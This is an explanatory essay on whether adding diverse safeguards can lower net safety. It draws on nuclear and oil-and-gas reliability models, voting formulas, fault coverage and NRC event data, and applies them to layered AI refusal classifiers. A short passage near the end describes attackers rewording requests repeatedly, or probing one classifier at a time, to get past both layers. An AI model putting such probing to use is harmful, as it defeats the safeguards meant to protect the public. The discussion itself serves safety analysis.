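# Can adding diverse safeguards make a system less safe?

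## What do diversity, spurious trips and net safety mean?

A safeguard is a device, program or procedure that detects a hazard and acts to stop or limit it. Nuclear reactors, airliners and chemical plants usually have several safeguards against the same hazard. Designers often choose different technology, sensors or manufacturers for each safeguard so that one hidden flaw cannot disable them all. Engineers call this diversity. Companies that run large AI systems do something similar when they put separate filters around a model already trained to refuse dangerous requests.

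An added safeguard also has parts that can break, and it can act when nothing is wrong. People may turn it off because it is a nuisance. The question is whether these harms can outweigh the protection, making a system with more varied safeguards less safe.

### One safeguard and its two errors

Suppose a heater keeps a vessel of liquid under pressure. A sensor measures the pressure, and a computer cuts the heat if the reading passes a fixed limit. The safeguard consists of the sensor, the decision rule and the shutdown action. A demand is an occasion when a real hazard requires the safeguard to act. In this example, a demand occurs when the pressure really is climbing towards the point at which the vessel bursts.

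Such a safeguard's output can be wrong in only a few ways. *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), by EPRI, the US power industry's research institute, lists three for a reactor protection function whose only output is yes or no. The function can fail to act when needed, act when not needed, or act too late. These failures are the same for every technology, though their causes differ (a division by zero can halt a processor, and a wiring mistake can set off a shutdown). Since a late answer protects the vessel no better than no answer, we can count both as one error, a missed demand, which is a failure to act when a hazard is present. The other error is a spurious trip, or false trip, which is an action when no hazard requires it.

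Nuclear regulators treat a false trip as a safety problem, not just a loss of production. The Multinational Design Evaluation Programme, through which national regulators compare their reviews of new reactors, gives the reasons in its *Common Position on Spurious Actuation* (2017). A spurious actuation, the nuclear term for a false trip or any other unintended operation, can put needless strain on safety equipment, interfere with other safety systems, or put the plant in a state that nobody has analysed. The regulators therefore ask designers to treat every plausible spurious actuation as an initiating event, meaning the possible start of an accident.

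### Why a copy is not enough

Redundancy means having more than one safeguard for the same hazard, whether or not they are alike. *When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) traces the modern form of the idea to the mathematician John von Neumann, who in 1956 was trying to compute reliably with thousands of unreliable vacuum tubes. He proposed feeding the same data to several identical machines and accepting the answer most of them gave. The whole system could then be more reliable than any of its parts. If two machines each seldom fail, they will hardly ever fail together, provided their failures are independent.

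That proviso often does not hold. A common-cause failure is the failure of several safeguards from one shared cause, such as a flood or a technician who makes the same mistake on each. Copying works fairly well against wear, because hardware degrades slowly and maintenance staff have time to find the first worn part before the next one fails. But a design flaw in software, as EPRI explains, lies dormant from the first day of operation until a particular condition activates it, and identical copies that meet that condition will all do the same wrong thing. If the programmer of the pressure computer made an error in converting high readings, three copies of the computer will all make that error, and the majority will be wrong. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 in much this way. Its guidance computer had an identical backup, and, as Downer recounts, the same oversized number shut down both.

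So the designer looks for a second safeguard that does not share the flaw. For example, the designer might back up the pressure computer, which is the main safeguard, with a temperature switch made of plain relays by another firm. Diversity is redundancy in which the safeguards differ in design, technology, inputs or makers so that they are less likely to fail together. In the nuclear industry, backups built differently from the main protection system are called diverse actuation systems. The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2018 guidance, *Criteria for Diverse Actuation Systems for Nuclear Power Plants*, lists six types of diversity: design, signal, equipment, function, development process and logic.

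Each type of diversity guards against different mistakes. Using different hardware protects against a manufacturing defect but not against an error in the requirements. If the specification for both boxes overstates what the vessel can withstand, both will act too late. Measuring a different quantity offers some protection against such an error, because somebody has to work out a separate limit for that quantity. EPRI cites several studies in which specification errors were a prominent, perhaps dominant, source of digital failures. If that is right, a designer who varies only the hardware protects against the less common flaw.

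Diversity is a matter of degree. Downer observes that designers with similar training tend to solve the same problem in similar ways. Two instruments that measure different quantities are still exposed to the same heat and vibration. In the experiments Downer cites, diverse designs were safer than identical copies but less safe than completely independent designs would have been.

Voting logic is the rule that turns several channels' signals into one action. Under "any one of two", either channel can cut the heat, so a demand goes unanswered only if both fail, but a mistake by either causes a false trip. "Both of two" requires the channels to agree, which prevents a false trip when only one is mistaken but leaves a demand unanswered if either fails. "Two of three" still gives the right result if one channel misses a demand or signals by mistake. A backup meant to act when the main safeguard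 has failed must be able to act alone, which requires "any one of two", and under that rule the false trips from both channels add up.

### Four ways an added layer can do harm

The most obvious drawback is extra false trips. The relay switch will sometimes cut the heat for no reason, adding to the false trips the computer already causes. The IAEA lists a higher risk of spurious actuation among the drawbacks of overusing diversity. It also notes that a false trip by the backup is likely to be just as hard on a plant as one by the main system, so its guidance allows a backup a looser target for failure on demand but not for spurious actuation.

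An added safeguard can also have faults that do damage without causing a trip. The temperature sensor needs a fitting in the vessel wall, and the fitting can leak. According to the IAEA, extra sensors in reactors add mechanical connections and points of failure, and expose the staff who maintain them to more radiation. Downer gives an invented example in which this kind of harm outweighs the benefit. If one engine failure in ten destroys the aircraft, an aeroplane with four engines can be more dangerous than one with two, although it is far less likely to lose all its power. The engines in his example are alike, so it concerns redundancy in general, but a part of a different design can also explode.

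Integration faults lie in how safeguards connect, synchronise or take precedence over one another, rather than inside any one safeguard. In the vessel example, cutting the heat is always safe, but many other actions are safe only in some situations. A valve, for example, may have to open in one kind of accident and stay shut in another. If the main safeguard signals it to open and the backup signals it to shut, a priority rule determines which signal takes effect, and that rule may be wrong for the accident in progress. EPRI counts the difficulty of choosing between conflicting diverse systems as a disadvantage of diversity. The device that combines the signals is another weak point, because its failure can disable all the safeguards that act through it. An integration fault can therefore cause a missed demand as well as a false trip, and the main safeguard may perform worse with a backup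 than it did alone.

Finally, added safeguards can reduce safety by affecting how people behave. An operator whose heater has cut out four times in a month for no reason may raise the limit, bypass the switch, or stop hurrying when the alarm sounds. Extra equipment also brings longer procedures, which the IAEA links to a greater potential for human error. The best-known argument that protection can backfire in this way is Sagan's (2004) *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which warned after the attacks of September 2001 that posting more guards at nuclear sites could increase the risks the guards were there to reduce. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, lists Sagan's three mechanisms: common-mode error, social shirking (each person leaves the work to the others) and overcompensation (people who feel better protected take larger risks). His simulation of a simple security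 system supported two of the three. Sagan's argument shows how people may respond to added protection, but it is not evidence about diverse designs, because guards are not devices and adding guards only adds more of the same safeguard.

### Net safety

The net safety of an added safeguard is the harm it prevents minus the harm it causes through spurious trips, new faults and people's reactions. If the result is negative, the system was safer without the safeguard.

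The relay switch prevents harm only when the pressure really rises, the computer fails to act, and the switch works. The computer would handle every other demand by itself. In a nuclear plant the backup is very rarely needed, and the IAEA gives this low expected frequency as its reason for accepting a looser target for it. But the switch can cause a false trip at any time while it is connected. A safeguard can therefore cause harm far more often than it prevents it and still be well worth having, because one burst vessel may be worse than a great many needless shutdowns. Whether the safeguard does more good than harm depends on both how often each outcome occurs and how severe it is.

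Net safety does not directly include financial losses. A shutdown that stops production for a day and hurts nobody leaves net safety unchanged, unless the lost production gives someone a motive to disable the switch.

The harm attributed to a diverse safeguard also depends on what it is compared with. Every false trip the relay switch causes counts against it if the alternative is no backup at all. If the alternative is a second copy of the computer, the only problems that count are those caused by using a different device, such as the need for a second set of procedures and spare parts, or disagreements that identical boxes would rarely have had. Much of the evidence that people cite against diversity is evidence against having a second safeguard of any kind.

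### The same terms in an AI system

A chatbot might have three safeguards. The first is the model's own training to refuse harmful requests. The second is an input classifier, a separate model that judges whether the user's request is harmful enough to block. The third is an output classifier, which does the same with the chatbot's answer. Text replaces the pressure reading, and withholding the answer replaces cutting the heat. A demand is a request whose answer would help somebody do real harm, and it is a missed demand if that answer reaches the user. The equivalent of a spurious trip is over-refusal, which means blocking or refusing a legitimate request. If any one of the three safeguards can stop an answer, the voting rule is "any one of three", and false trips tend to accumulate in the same way.

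It is less clear whether the three are diverse. The two classifiers read different text, which is a kind of signal diversity. But if the developer builds both from the same underlying model, or trains them on the same collection of harmful examples, a disguise that gets past one may well get past the other. That would be a common-cause failure, like the shared specification error.

The analogy is weaker when comparing the harm from false trips. A reactor trip abruptly takes a very large machine out of a steady state, and pumps, valves and operators all have to respond. The company that owns the plant loses output and knows it at once. When a chatbot refuses a question, the computer is unaffected, and the harm falls on the person who asked, who has no say in where the company sets the threshold. That person may suffer a minute's irritation or miss advice about a drug dose, and the company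 may never learn which. One false trip will usually do far less damage in a chatbot than in a reactor, although a classifier stopping an AI agent halfway through a series of payments is perhaps closer to the reactor case. What counts as an error also differs. The pressure in a vessel is either dangerous or not, but the harm in a question about toxic chemicals depends partly on who is asking, so two honest reviewers may disagree about whether a refusal was a false trip.

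### Costs, diminishing returns and net harm

Three claims about diversity are easily confused. The first is that diversity has drawbacks, which few people dispute. The IAEA, which publishes guidance on building diverse backups, lists them itself. The second is that diversity has diminishing returns, so each further layer adds less protection than the one before. The IAEA accepts this too, at least where several control systems operate the same pumps and valves, because a stuck valve won't open however many systems signal it to. The third is that an added diverse layer makes the system less safe overall.

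The claim of net harm does not follow from the other two, that redundancy has costs and that it helps less than expected. In *On the Limitations of Redundancies in the Improvement of System Reliability*, Paté-Cornell, Dillon and Guikema (2004) criticise managers who expect a redundant component to halve the chance of failure, because redundant components rarely fail independently. But they hold that redundancy generally does reduce the chance of failure, at a cost.

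Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan by changing one assumption in his model of shirking. In Sagan's model, a lone guard is 75 percent effective and every additional guard lowers the effectiveness of each by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is worth nothing. Bunn instead had each new guard multiply colleagues' effectiveness by 0.85. The force then becomes much more effective than it ever is in Sagan's version, and although its effectiveness eventually declines, it does not collapse. With a multiplier of 0.95, effectiveness rises to almost 100 percent and stays there up to fifteen guards, the most Bunn plotted. Guards shirk in all three versions, but whether more guards mean less security depends on how strong the effect is, and Bunn found no public data on that.

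In Bunn's view, Sagan's argument proves that the size of a guard force needs careful thought, but not that more guards would fail to help. The same reservation applies to diverse safeguards. Diversity makes a system less safe only if it causes more harm than it prevents, so judging its effect requires an estimate of the accidents that the added layer prevents as well as a list of its drawbacks.

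## How does an extra layer change missed hazards and false trips?

To estimate net safety, an engineer needs to know how likely each safeguard is to miss a demand and how likely it is to trip when nothing is wrong. These probabilities and the voting rule determine both error rates for the whole arrangement. The worked examples below use round, illustrative figures, not measurements of any plant or AI system.

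### Voting with independent channels

In the pressure vessel example, each sensor and its decision rule form a channel. A channel misses a demand with probability *m* and gives a false signal at a given moment of normal pressure with probability *f*. We assume for now that the channels are alike and fail independently, so the chance of two failing together is the product of their separate chances.

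Under "any one of two", the pair misses a demand only if both channels miss it, which has probability *m*². The heater stays on only if neither channel trips falsely, which has probability (1 − *f*)², so the chance of a false trip is 1 − (1 − *f*)², or 2*f* − *f*². "Both of two" swaps the two formulas, so the chance of a miss becomes 2*m* − *m*² and the chance of a false trip becomes *f*².

Under "two of three", the group misses a demand if at least two channels miss it. Exactly two can miss in three ways, each with probability *m*²(1 − *m*), and all three miss with probability *m*³. The sum is 3*m*² − 2*m*³, and the formula for false trips has the same form. If each channel has a 1% chance of a miss and a 2% chance of a false trip, the results are as follows.

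| Voting rule | Missed demand | With *m* = 1% | False trip | With *f* = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | *m* | 1% | *f* | 2% |
| Any one of two | *m*² | 0.01% | 2*f* − *f*² | 3.96% |
| Both of two | 2*m* − *m*² | 1.99% | *f*² | 0.04% |
| Two of three | 3*m*² − 2*m*³ | about 0.03% | 3*f*² − 2*f*³ | about 0.12% |

Adding a second channel that can act alone makes misses 100 times rarer but nearly doubles false trips. Requiring both channels to agree makes false trips 50 times rarer but nearly doubles misses. Two-of-three voting, which requires a third channel and a device to count the votes, reduces both errors compared with one channel.

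The same trade-off holds for any number of channels. If *k* out of *n* channels must signal before the safeguard acts, *k* false signals will also set it off, so the arrangement tolerates *n* − *k* dead channels and *k* − 1 channels that signal falsely. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* sets out these tolerances for arrangements of up to four channels. The two tolerances add up to *n* − 1, so each new channel adds tolerance of one more fault, and the voting rule determines which kind. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, points out that an industry technical report gives an incorrect false-trip formula for two-of-four voting because its writers overlooked the reversal.

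Designers cannot always choose the rule. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Safety Instrumented Systems* that two shutdown valves in the same pipe always work as "any one of two", because the flow stops if either closes. She also notes that a computer with a standby that takes over only when a self-test finds a fault still counts as a single channel for safety. The standby mainly helps keep the plant running.

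A diverse backup will usually have different error rates from the main safeguard. The chance that both miss a hazard is the product of their miss rates, while their false-trip rates nearly add. Suppose the relay switch misses 5% of demands and gives false signals 5% of the time, while the computer still misses 1% and gives false signals 2% of the time. Together they miss 0.05% of demands, a 20-fold improvement over the computer alone, but false trips rise from 2% to 6.9%. A backup can therefore help even if it is poor at catching hazards, but nearly all of its false signals trip the whole system. This supports the IAEA's position that a backup may have a looser target for failure on demand but not for spurious actuation.

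### When channels fail together

Engineers often represent shared causes of failure with a single number, the beta-factor (β). Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, define it as the fraction of a component's failures that result in a common-cause failure. Suppose β is a tenth for misses. Each channel still misses 1% of demands, 0.1% from a cause that disables both channels and 0.9% from causes of its own. Under "any one of two", the pair misses about 0.1% + (0.9% × 0.9%), or 0.108%. The second channel now makes misses about 9 times rarer instead of 100 times, while false trips still nearly double.

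Nearly all the remaining misses come from the shared cause, so better or more numerous copies hardly help. Adding a third copy under an "any one of three" rule lowers misses only from 0.108% to 0.100%, and raises false trips from 3.96% to 5.88%. The second channel removed 0.89 percentage points of misses and the third removed only 0.008, yet each added almost two points of false trips. Adding more copies can therefore do net harm, because each new copy prevents fewer misses than the last but adds nearly as many false trips.

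A third channel of a different design avoids the problem if the shared cause does not affect it. If it misses 1% of demands independently of the other two, the three together miss about 0.001%, a hundredth of what three identical channels miss. This gain from diversity depends entirely on how independent the new channel is.

Field data suggest that copies fail together more often than designers have assumed. Hauge and colleagues reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations, looking for dangerous failures that shared a cause. They recommended beta-factors of 11% to 20%, depending on the equipment, compared with 5% to 7% in a 2013 industry handbook. For shutdown valves, the figure rose from 5% to 12%. If each valve misses 1% of demands, that change means a second valve reduces missed demands about 8-fold instead of about 17-fold.

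The results varied widely between installations, and some installations had no shared failures for certain kinds of equipment. More importantly, the study covered only components of the same type. It is good evidence that adding identical components helps less than expected, which is a reason to consider diversity. But it does not show how much lower β would be for devices of different designs, the figure designers most need when choosing between a copy and a diverse backup.

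False trips can have shared causes too. Sunlight reflecting off a metal surface might set off two flame detectors at once. Under "any one of two", shared causes reduce the total number of false trips, because an event that trips both channels produces one false trip, while two separate events would produce two. If the channels share a tenth of their false signals, the pair's false-trip chance is 3.77%, compared with 3.96% for independent channels. If they share half, it is 2.99%, and if they share all of them, it is 2%, the same as for one channel.

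Correlation instead makes false trips more likely when the channels must agree. For any two channels, the chance that at least one signals falsely plus the chance that both do equals the sum of their individual chances, so correlation raises the false-trip chance under "both of two" by as much as it lowers it under "any one of two". If the channels share a tenth of their false signals, the false-trip chance rises from 0.04% to 0.23% under "both of two" and from 0.12% to 0.30% under "two of three".

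Diversity therefore slightly increases false trips even when the engineering is good, because a device different enough not to share the main safeguard's misses will probably not share its false signals either. Suppose a copy shares 20% of both kinds of error, a diverse device shares only 2%, and both have the same 1% miss rate and 2% false-trip rate as before. Adding the copy brings misses down to 0.21% and false trips up to 3.57%. Adding the diverse device gives 0.03% and 3.92%. Compared with the copy, the diverse device makes misses about seven times rarer and adds 0.35 percentage points of false trips. Unless the diverse device is itself more prone to false signals, most of the increase from the original 2% comes from adding a second device of any kind, since even the copy raises the rate to 3.57%.

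### How the oil and gas industry calculates false-trip rates

The chance of a false signal "at some moment" is useful for comparing voting rules, but plant engineers need to know how many false trips to expect each year. In the standard treatment for oil and gas, *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, Lundteigen and Rausand (2008) separate three events that people often confuse. A spurious operation is a false action by one element, such as a smoke detector. A spurious trip occurs when the whole safety function acts without a demand, and a spurious shutdown occurs when the process partly or fully stops. Under two-of-three voting, one faulty detector causes a spurious operation but no trip or shutdown. Without a clear definition, people had been calculating false-trip rates in many different ways, as Lundteigen (2009) observed in *Safety instrumented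 systems in the oil and gas industry*.

The calculation treats the sensors, the computer and the valves as separate groups and adds up their false-trip rates. For each group, Lundteigen and Rausand count three sources of false trips:

- Internal faults make an element act without cause.
- False demands come from outside. The safeguard may mistake something harmless for a hazard, as when a detector takes reflected sunlight for a fire, or it may respond correctly to something real but unintended, such as a welder's flame.
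- Detected faults cause a trip when the design shuts the process down after a self-test finds that an element could no longer respond to a demand.

The last source is a deliberate choice to accept more false trips in return for fewer missed demands. Engineers make a similar choice when they design a safeguard to shut the process down if the safeguard loses power. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) explains that this design makes the safeguard prone to spurious activation.

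For internal faults, let λ (lambda) be the number of times a year that one channel acts falsely. Under "any one of *n*", the rate for the group is simply *n*λ, or for dissimilar channels the sum of their separate rates. Under "two of three", one channel's false signal does nothing unless a second channel also signals falsely before somebody repairs the first. The rate is approximately

6 × [(1 − β)λ]² × repair time + βλ

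where β is now the shared fraction of false operations. Suppose each channel acts falsely once in ten years, repairs take three days and β is a tenth. Independent faults then cause 0.0004 trips a year and shared faults cause 0.01, so the group trips falsely about once a century. Two such channels under "any one of two" would do so about once in five years. Since the shared term accounts for some 96% of the two-of-three rate, it is easy to see why a handbook that Ye cites leaves out the independent term altogether.

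Missed hazards and false trips need separate beta-factors because their causes differ. In Lundteigen and Rausand's example, a stuck actuator can prevent a valve from closing but cannot make it close too early. A beta-factor from records of missed demands, such as the 12% for shutdown valves, therefore cannot simply be used in the false-trip formula.

Experts do not fully agree on the formula for two channels. If we leave detected faults aside, Lundteigen and Rausand's comparison of methods includes three versions for "any one of two". The first, (2 − β)λ, counts an event that trips both channels as one trip. The second, 2λ, counts it twice, and the third, 2λ + βλ, counts it three times. Shared causes can correctly lower the trip rate if λ already includes the shared events, although Lundteigen and Rausand call this "slightly odd" in the same lecture slides. With the figures used above, the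 three versions give 0.19, 0.20 and 0.21 false trips a year. The difference is too small to affect many design decisions, and uncertainty about λ will usually matter more.

All these rates describe parts that fail at random, but a design error can also cause a false trip. In *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation*, Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021) looked for such errors in nuclear control systems using model checking, in which a computer searches through a design's possible states. A device with such an error will trip every time the triggering condition recurs, however reliable its parts are. A new diverse layer has little operating history, so a rate based on parts data may underestimate how often it will trip falsely.

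Industry standards treat false trips rather inconsistently. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classes them as safe failures because they put the equipment into its safe state. IEC 61511, the version for the process industries, requires designers to specify the highest acceptable rate of false trips, although Ye reports that engineers often ignore this requirement. The word "safe" is misleading because restarting after a false trip has its own hazards, and according to Lundteigen and Rausand, the trip can also create a hazard directly, for example when a valve on the outlet of a production separator (a vessel that separates oil, gas and water) closes without reason.

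### Failures that spread to the whole system

The voting formulas assume that one channel's failure doesn't affect the others, but a short circuit in the relay switch might cut off power to the computer, or a faulty unit might jam a cable that the others use. Myers and Rauzy (2008) describe fault coverage as a system's ability to "isolate and correctly accommodate failures of redundant elements", and add that it is generally imperfect in aircraft and spacecraft systems. An uncontained fault can bring down the whole system even with plenty of spare units.

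The idea comes from early work on computers that could keep working despite faults. Engineers have recognised its importance since 1969, according to the book chapter *Imperfect Fault Coverage*. *Reliability Modeling for Fault-Tolerant Computers* (Bouricius, Carter and colleagues, 1971) summarised four years of the group's mathematical work on such machines.

The simplest model has *n* identical units, any one of which can do the job. Each unit works with probability *p* and fails with probability *q* = 1 − *p*. When a unit fails, the system contains the failure with probability *c*, called the coverage. The system works if it contains every failure and at least one unit is still running.

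A single unit either works or has a contained failure with probability *p* + *qc*. The chance that this is true of all *n* units is (*p* + *qc*)ⁿ. That figure includes the case in which every unit has failed and every failure is contained, which leaves nothing running, so we subtract its probability, (*qc*)ⁿ:

reliability = (*p* + *qc*)ⁿ − (*qc*)ⁿ

With *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.95, reliability is 0.900 for one unit, 0.981 for two, 0.984 for three and 0.980 for four, so three units are best. Adding a fourth lowers the chance of running out of working units by about 0.08 percentage points but raises the chance of an uncontained failure by about 0.49 points. Each further unit lowers reliability, and a system with 22 units would be less reliable than a single unit. Downer's hypothetical aeroplane, on which one engine failure in ten is catastrophic, has 90% coverage.

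Later work confirmed that other systems also have an optimum. Amari, Dugan and Misra (1999), in *Optimal reliability of systems subject to imperfect fault-coverage*, worked out how to maximise reliability for several kinds of system, including those with *k*-out-of-*n* voting, and allowed for common-cause failures and non-identical units. *Achievable Limits on the Reliability of k-out-of-n:G Systems* (2008) also reports an optimum level of redundancy when coverage is imperfect. The mathematics is secure, but determining whether a real system has passed its optimum requires measuring or estimating its coverage.

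Adding a second identical unit lowers reliability only if more than half of all unit failures bring down the system. The two-unit system works if both units work (*p*²) or if one works and the other's failure is contained (2*pqc*). The sum exceeds *p*, the reliability of one unit alone, only when the coverage *c* is greater than one half. Few competent designs can have coverage that low, so the model gives little support to the idea that adding a first backup of equal quality is often a mistake.

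However, a diverse backup may not be as good as the main unit. Suppose the main unit fails once in a thousand uses and the backup fails once in ten, with 95% coverage for both. Adding the backup raises the system's failure rate from 0.1% to about 0.51%, because one backup failure in twenty also disables the main unit. Coverage would have to exceed 99.1% for this backup to improve reliability. The better the main safeguard, the more important it is that a backup failure cannot disable it.

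Diversity can raise or lower coverage. A designer who builds the backup from different technology may also give it separate power supplies and wiring, which keep faults from spreading. But two different devices may need a converter or a priority circuit between them, which gives faults a new path. Coverage can also change as units fail. In a system that finds faults by comparing outputs, two of three units can outvote a faulty third, but when only two remain and they disagree, the comparison alone cannot show which is wrong. *Reliability of systems subjected to imperfect fault coverage* (Levitin, Ng and colleagues, 2013) reviews models in which coverage changes this way, called fault-level coverage models, along with models that assign a coverage to each element.

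### The break-even rule

In yearly figures, the net safety of an added layer is positive if

demands per year × reduction in the chance of a miss × harm per miss > extra false trips per year × harm per false trip + yearly harm from new faults

Suppose the vessel has one real pressure emergency every ten years, or 0.1 demands a year. With a tenth of misses shared, the second channel reduces the chance of a miss from 1% to 0.108%, a reduction of 0.00892. It therefore prevents 0.000892 missed demands a year, or one in roughly 1,100 years. If it causes 0.2 extra false trips a year and introduces no new faults, it pays only if

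harm per false trip < (0.000892 ÷ 0.2) × harm per miss

which means that a false trip must do less than about 1/220 of the harm of a miss. We can also read the figure as a frequency. If the only danger in a false trip is that the restart may go wrong and burst the vessel, the second channel is worth having as long as fewer than about one restart in 220 ends that way. For many industrial processes that is probably an easy condition to meet.

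The answer is less sensitive to correlation than the earlier comparison suggests, because net safety depends on the number of misses prevented rather than the ratio between the old miss rate and the new one. Without any shared misses, the threshold would be about 1/200. Correlation cut the improvement from 100-fold to 9-fold, but the second channel still prevents nine-tenths of the misses it would have prevented if it were independent.

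A third identical channel lowers the chance of a miss by only 0.00008, so if it also adds 0.2 false trips a year, its threshold is about 1/25,000. If a restart burst the vessel once in 10,000 times, the second channel would be worth adding but the third would not. The threshold is also lower when the main safeguard is already excellent. If each channel missed only 0.1% of demands, the threshold for adding the second would fall to about 1/2,200. The threshold also falls in proportion to the demand rate, so with one pressure emergency in a thousand years, it would be about 1/22,000 for the original second channel.

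New faults can outweigh a layer's benefit even when they are very rare. Suppose the temperature sensor's fitting has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a leak as harmful as a missed demand. The expected harm from leaks would then equal 0.001 missed demands a year, more than the 0.000892 that the layer prevents. The vessel would be safer without the relay switch even if false trips did no harm. Engineers who concentrate on false trips may overlook this, because a fault that occurs once in a thousand years will probably never appear in the plant's records.

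Two-of-three voting produces fewer misses and fewer false trips than a single channel. If the channels share a tenth of each type of error, misses fall from 1% to 0.12% and false trips from 2% to 0.30%. With no extra false trips to weigh against the reduction in misses, only new faults, including those in the voting device, can make the arrangement worse than one channel.

For an AI classifier, the natural unit is requests, rather than the years a plant engineer uses. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful and an added classifier has the same effect as our second channel, reducing misses by 0.89 percentage points and adding 1.96 points of false refusals on legitimate requests. The layer then reduces total harm if a false refusal does less than about 1/22,000 of the harm of a miss. Most people would consider that condition easy to meet for a classifier that guards against help with a mass-casualty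 weapon, but it is much harder to meet for one that guards against mildly offensive jokes. The result depends heavily on the share of requests that are harmful, which is hard to measure because people with bad intentions try to look ordinary.

### Attackers who adapt and people who react

All these formulas use a fixed chance of a miss. That is reasonable for a pressure vessel, but a person trying to extract dangerous instructions from a chatbot looks for weak points and can try again after every refusal. If each attempt had an independent 0.108% chance of getting past both layers, a hundred attempts would have about a 10% chance of at least one success, and a thousand would have about 66%. Someone who learns from each refusal should do better. Once they find wording that defeats both layers, it may keep working until the developer notices, and the average miss rate from a fixed set of test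 requests will then be far too low.

It is unclear whether deliberate attacks strengthen or weaken the case for diverse safeguards, and probability models built for random faults cannot settle the question. Adding a classifier of a different design may force an attacker to disguise a request so that it passes both layers at once, which could be much harder than beating two similar layers. But an attacker who can tell which layer blocked a request can work on one at a time, in which case the second layer adds to the work without multiplying it.

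The formulas also assume that people treat a safeguard the same way however often it interrupts them. Ye warns that frequent false trips undermine operators' trust and may lead them to bypass a safety function temporarily or permanently. Even a little bypassing can undo the benefit of an extra channel. In the vessel example, the second channel lowers the chance of a miss by 0.89 percentage points. If the extra false trips lead operators to switch off both channels for 0.9% of the time, about 78 hours a year, the vessel is no better protected than it was with one channel that was never switched off. This assumes that demands are as likely during those hours as at any other time.

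## What do nuclear plant records show about faults and false trips?

The pressure vessel examples used illustrative rates. Nuclear plants have real records, because US operators must report many equipment failures, safety system malfunctions and human errors to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The reports describe plenty of faults in digital controls and protection computers but contain much less about diverse backups, so most of this evidence relates to diversity only indirectly.

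### Why an unneeded shutdown carries risk

A reactor protection system compares measurements such as coolant pressure, temperature and neutron levels with fixed limits. If a measurement passes its limit, the system releases the control rods into the core, which stops the chain reaction. Engineers call this a reactor trip or scram. The fuel still gives off heat from radioactive decay, so pumps must keep supplying water long afterwards. The turbine also stops, and auxiliary pumps may have to take over from the main feedwater pumps. Core damage after an ordinary trip is very unlikely because several pieces of cooling equipment would have to fail, but every trip is another occasion when they could.

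A diverse actuation system does part of the main protection system's job with separate equipment. Some of these systems release the rods by another route, while others stop the turbine and start the auxiliary feedwater pumps. A backup that releases the rods by mistake at least shuts the reactor down, and the remaining danger is a loss of cooling. But if a backup stops the turbine by mistake, the reactor is still at power with less steam carrying its heat away, so the false trip creates a real demand on the main protection system.

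Shutting down early can also be the least disruptive response to a real problem. The NRC describes "anticipatory" trip signals, which act at the start of a disturbance, as a way to limit it and avoid having to use emergency equipment. A false trip disrupts the plant without that benefit.

When the NRC issued a rule on backup shutdown equipment in 1984, it also urged operators to reduce automatic reactor trips, or scrams. According to the NRC's *Regulatory Effectiveness of the Anticipated Transient Without Scram Rule* (2003), the average fell from about four per reactor in 1983 to about 0.5 per reactor per year from 1997 onward.

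Risk studies by the plants' owners give a rough upper limit on the risk of core damage from a single trip. In figures from the early 1990s collected by the NRC, the estimate for Palo Verde in Arizona was nine core-damage accidents per 100,000 reactor-years. If a reactor there tripped once a year, the average chance of core damage per trip would be at most about 1 in 11,000. The real figure should be lower, because the total includes accidents that begin with something worse than a trip, such as a broken coolant pipe. For San Onofre in California, the same reasoning gives an upper limit of about 1 in 33,000.

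### Digital faults since 1997

The most recent count of digital faults is in the NRC's *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (2026), by Tao Liu and Zhegang Ma of Idaho National Laboratory. From 2016 to 2023, US operators filed 1,580 licensee event reports, which the regulator requires. Liu and Ma used a keyword search to select 206 of them, read those, and kept 43 that involved digital instrumentation and control. US reactors had about 340 unexpected trips over the same period, and the researchers attributed 19 of them (5.6%) to digital failures.

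Most of the 43 events did not involve safeguards. Turbine controls accounted for about nine events (21.4%) and feedwater controls for about eight (19%), compared with about three (7.1%) for reactor protection systems and two (4.8%) for the systems that start emergency equipment. None of the systems named in the NRC study is a diverse backup. One could be among the "other systems", which account for about a sixth of the events, but the study's appendix lists only the plant, report number and date for each event.

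The 19 trips are therefore not a count of false trips by safeguards. If a failed feedwater controller lets the water level in a steam generator drop, a protection system that shuts down the reactor is working correctly, because the low water level is a real hazard. A study of diversity would need to separate such trips from those in which the safeguard itself was at fault.

From 2016 to 2023, the number of digital events rose from five to eight while the total number of event reports fell from 364 to 144, so the digital share rose from 1.37% to 5.56%. If the number of digital events had stayed at five, their share would still have risen to about 3.5%. A few plants also have a large effect on such small numbers. River Bend in Louisiana filed seven of the 43 reports, and Vogtle 3 in Georgia filed three of the eight in 2023.

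Few of the events were the random part failures on which the false-trip formulas are based. Of the 23 hardware events, the researchers attributed eight to design, manufacturing or installation, seven to human error and only five to ageing or other internal component faults. Most of the 20 software events came from errors in design, logic or settings.

Earlier studies that the NRC researchers reviewed give some support to both redundancy and diversity. A 1998 study attributed most false trips in digital systems to electromagnetic interference. It also found that some systems were more likely to trip falsely because they had too little redundant hardware, so a single fault could trip them. This agrees with the earlier calculation that two-of-three voting produces fewer false trips than one channel. Brookhaven National Laboratory examined 97 digital events between 2005 and 2016 and classed 18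 as potential or confirmed common-cause failures, which diversity is meant to prevent.

The Idaho researchers also searched a larger industry database that includes problems too minor for a formal report to the regulator. In *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, Liu, Ma and Lane (2026) narrowed 2,104 events from 1997 to 2023 down to 636 that potentially involved digital equipment. More than half concerned radiation monitors or the plant's general process computer. The researchers warn against measuring risk by how often failures occur, because many of these systems only display information or support other work.

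The larger database has less detail about causes. The cause is unknown for 433 of its 489 hardware events and 109 of its 178 software events (31 events involved both). The analysis also depends on keywords, cause codes and individual judgement, and Liu and colleagues don't measure how often two reviewers would classify an event the same way.

Neither database consistently records how many digital devices the plants had, how long they ran or how often they had to act. Forty-three failures among a few hundred devices would be much more worrying than 43 among many thousands. Without these figures, nobody can turn the counts into reliable failure rates or tell whether digital equipment became less reliable or simply more common.

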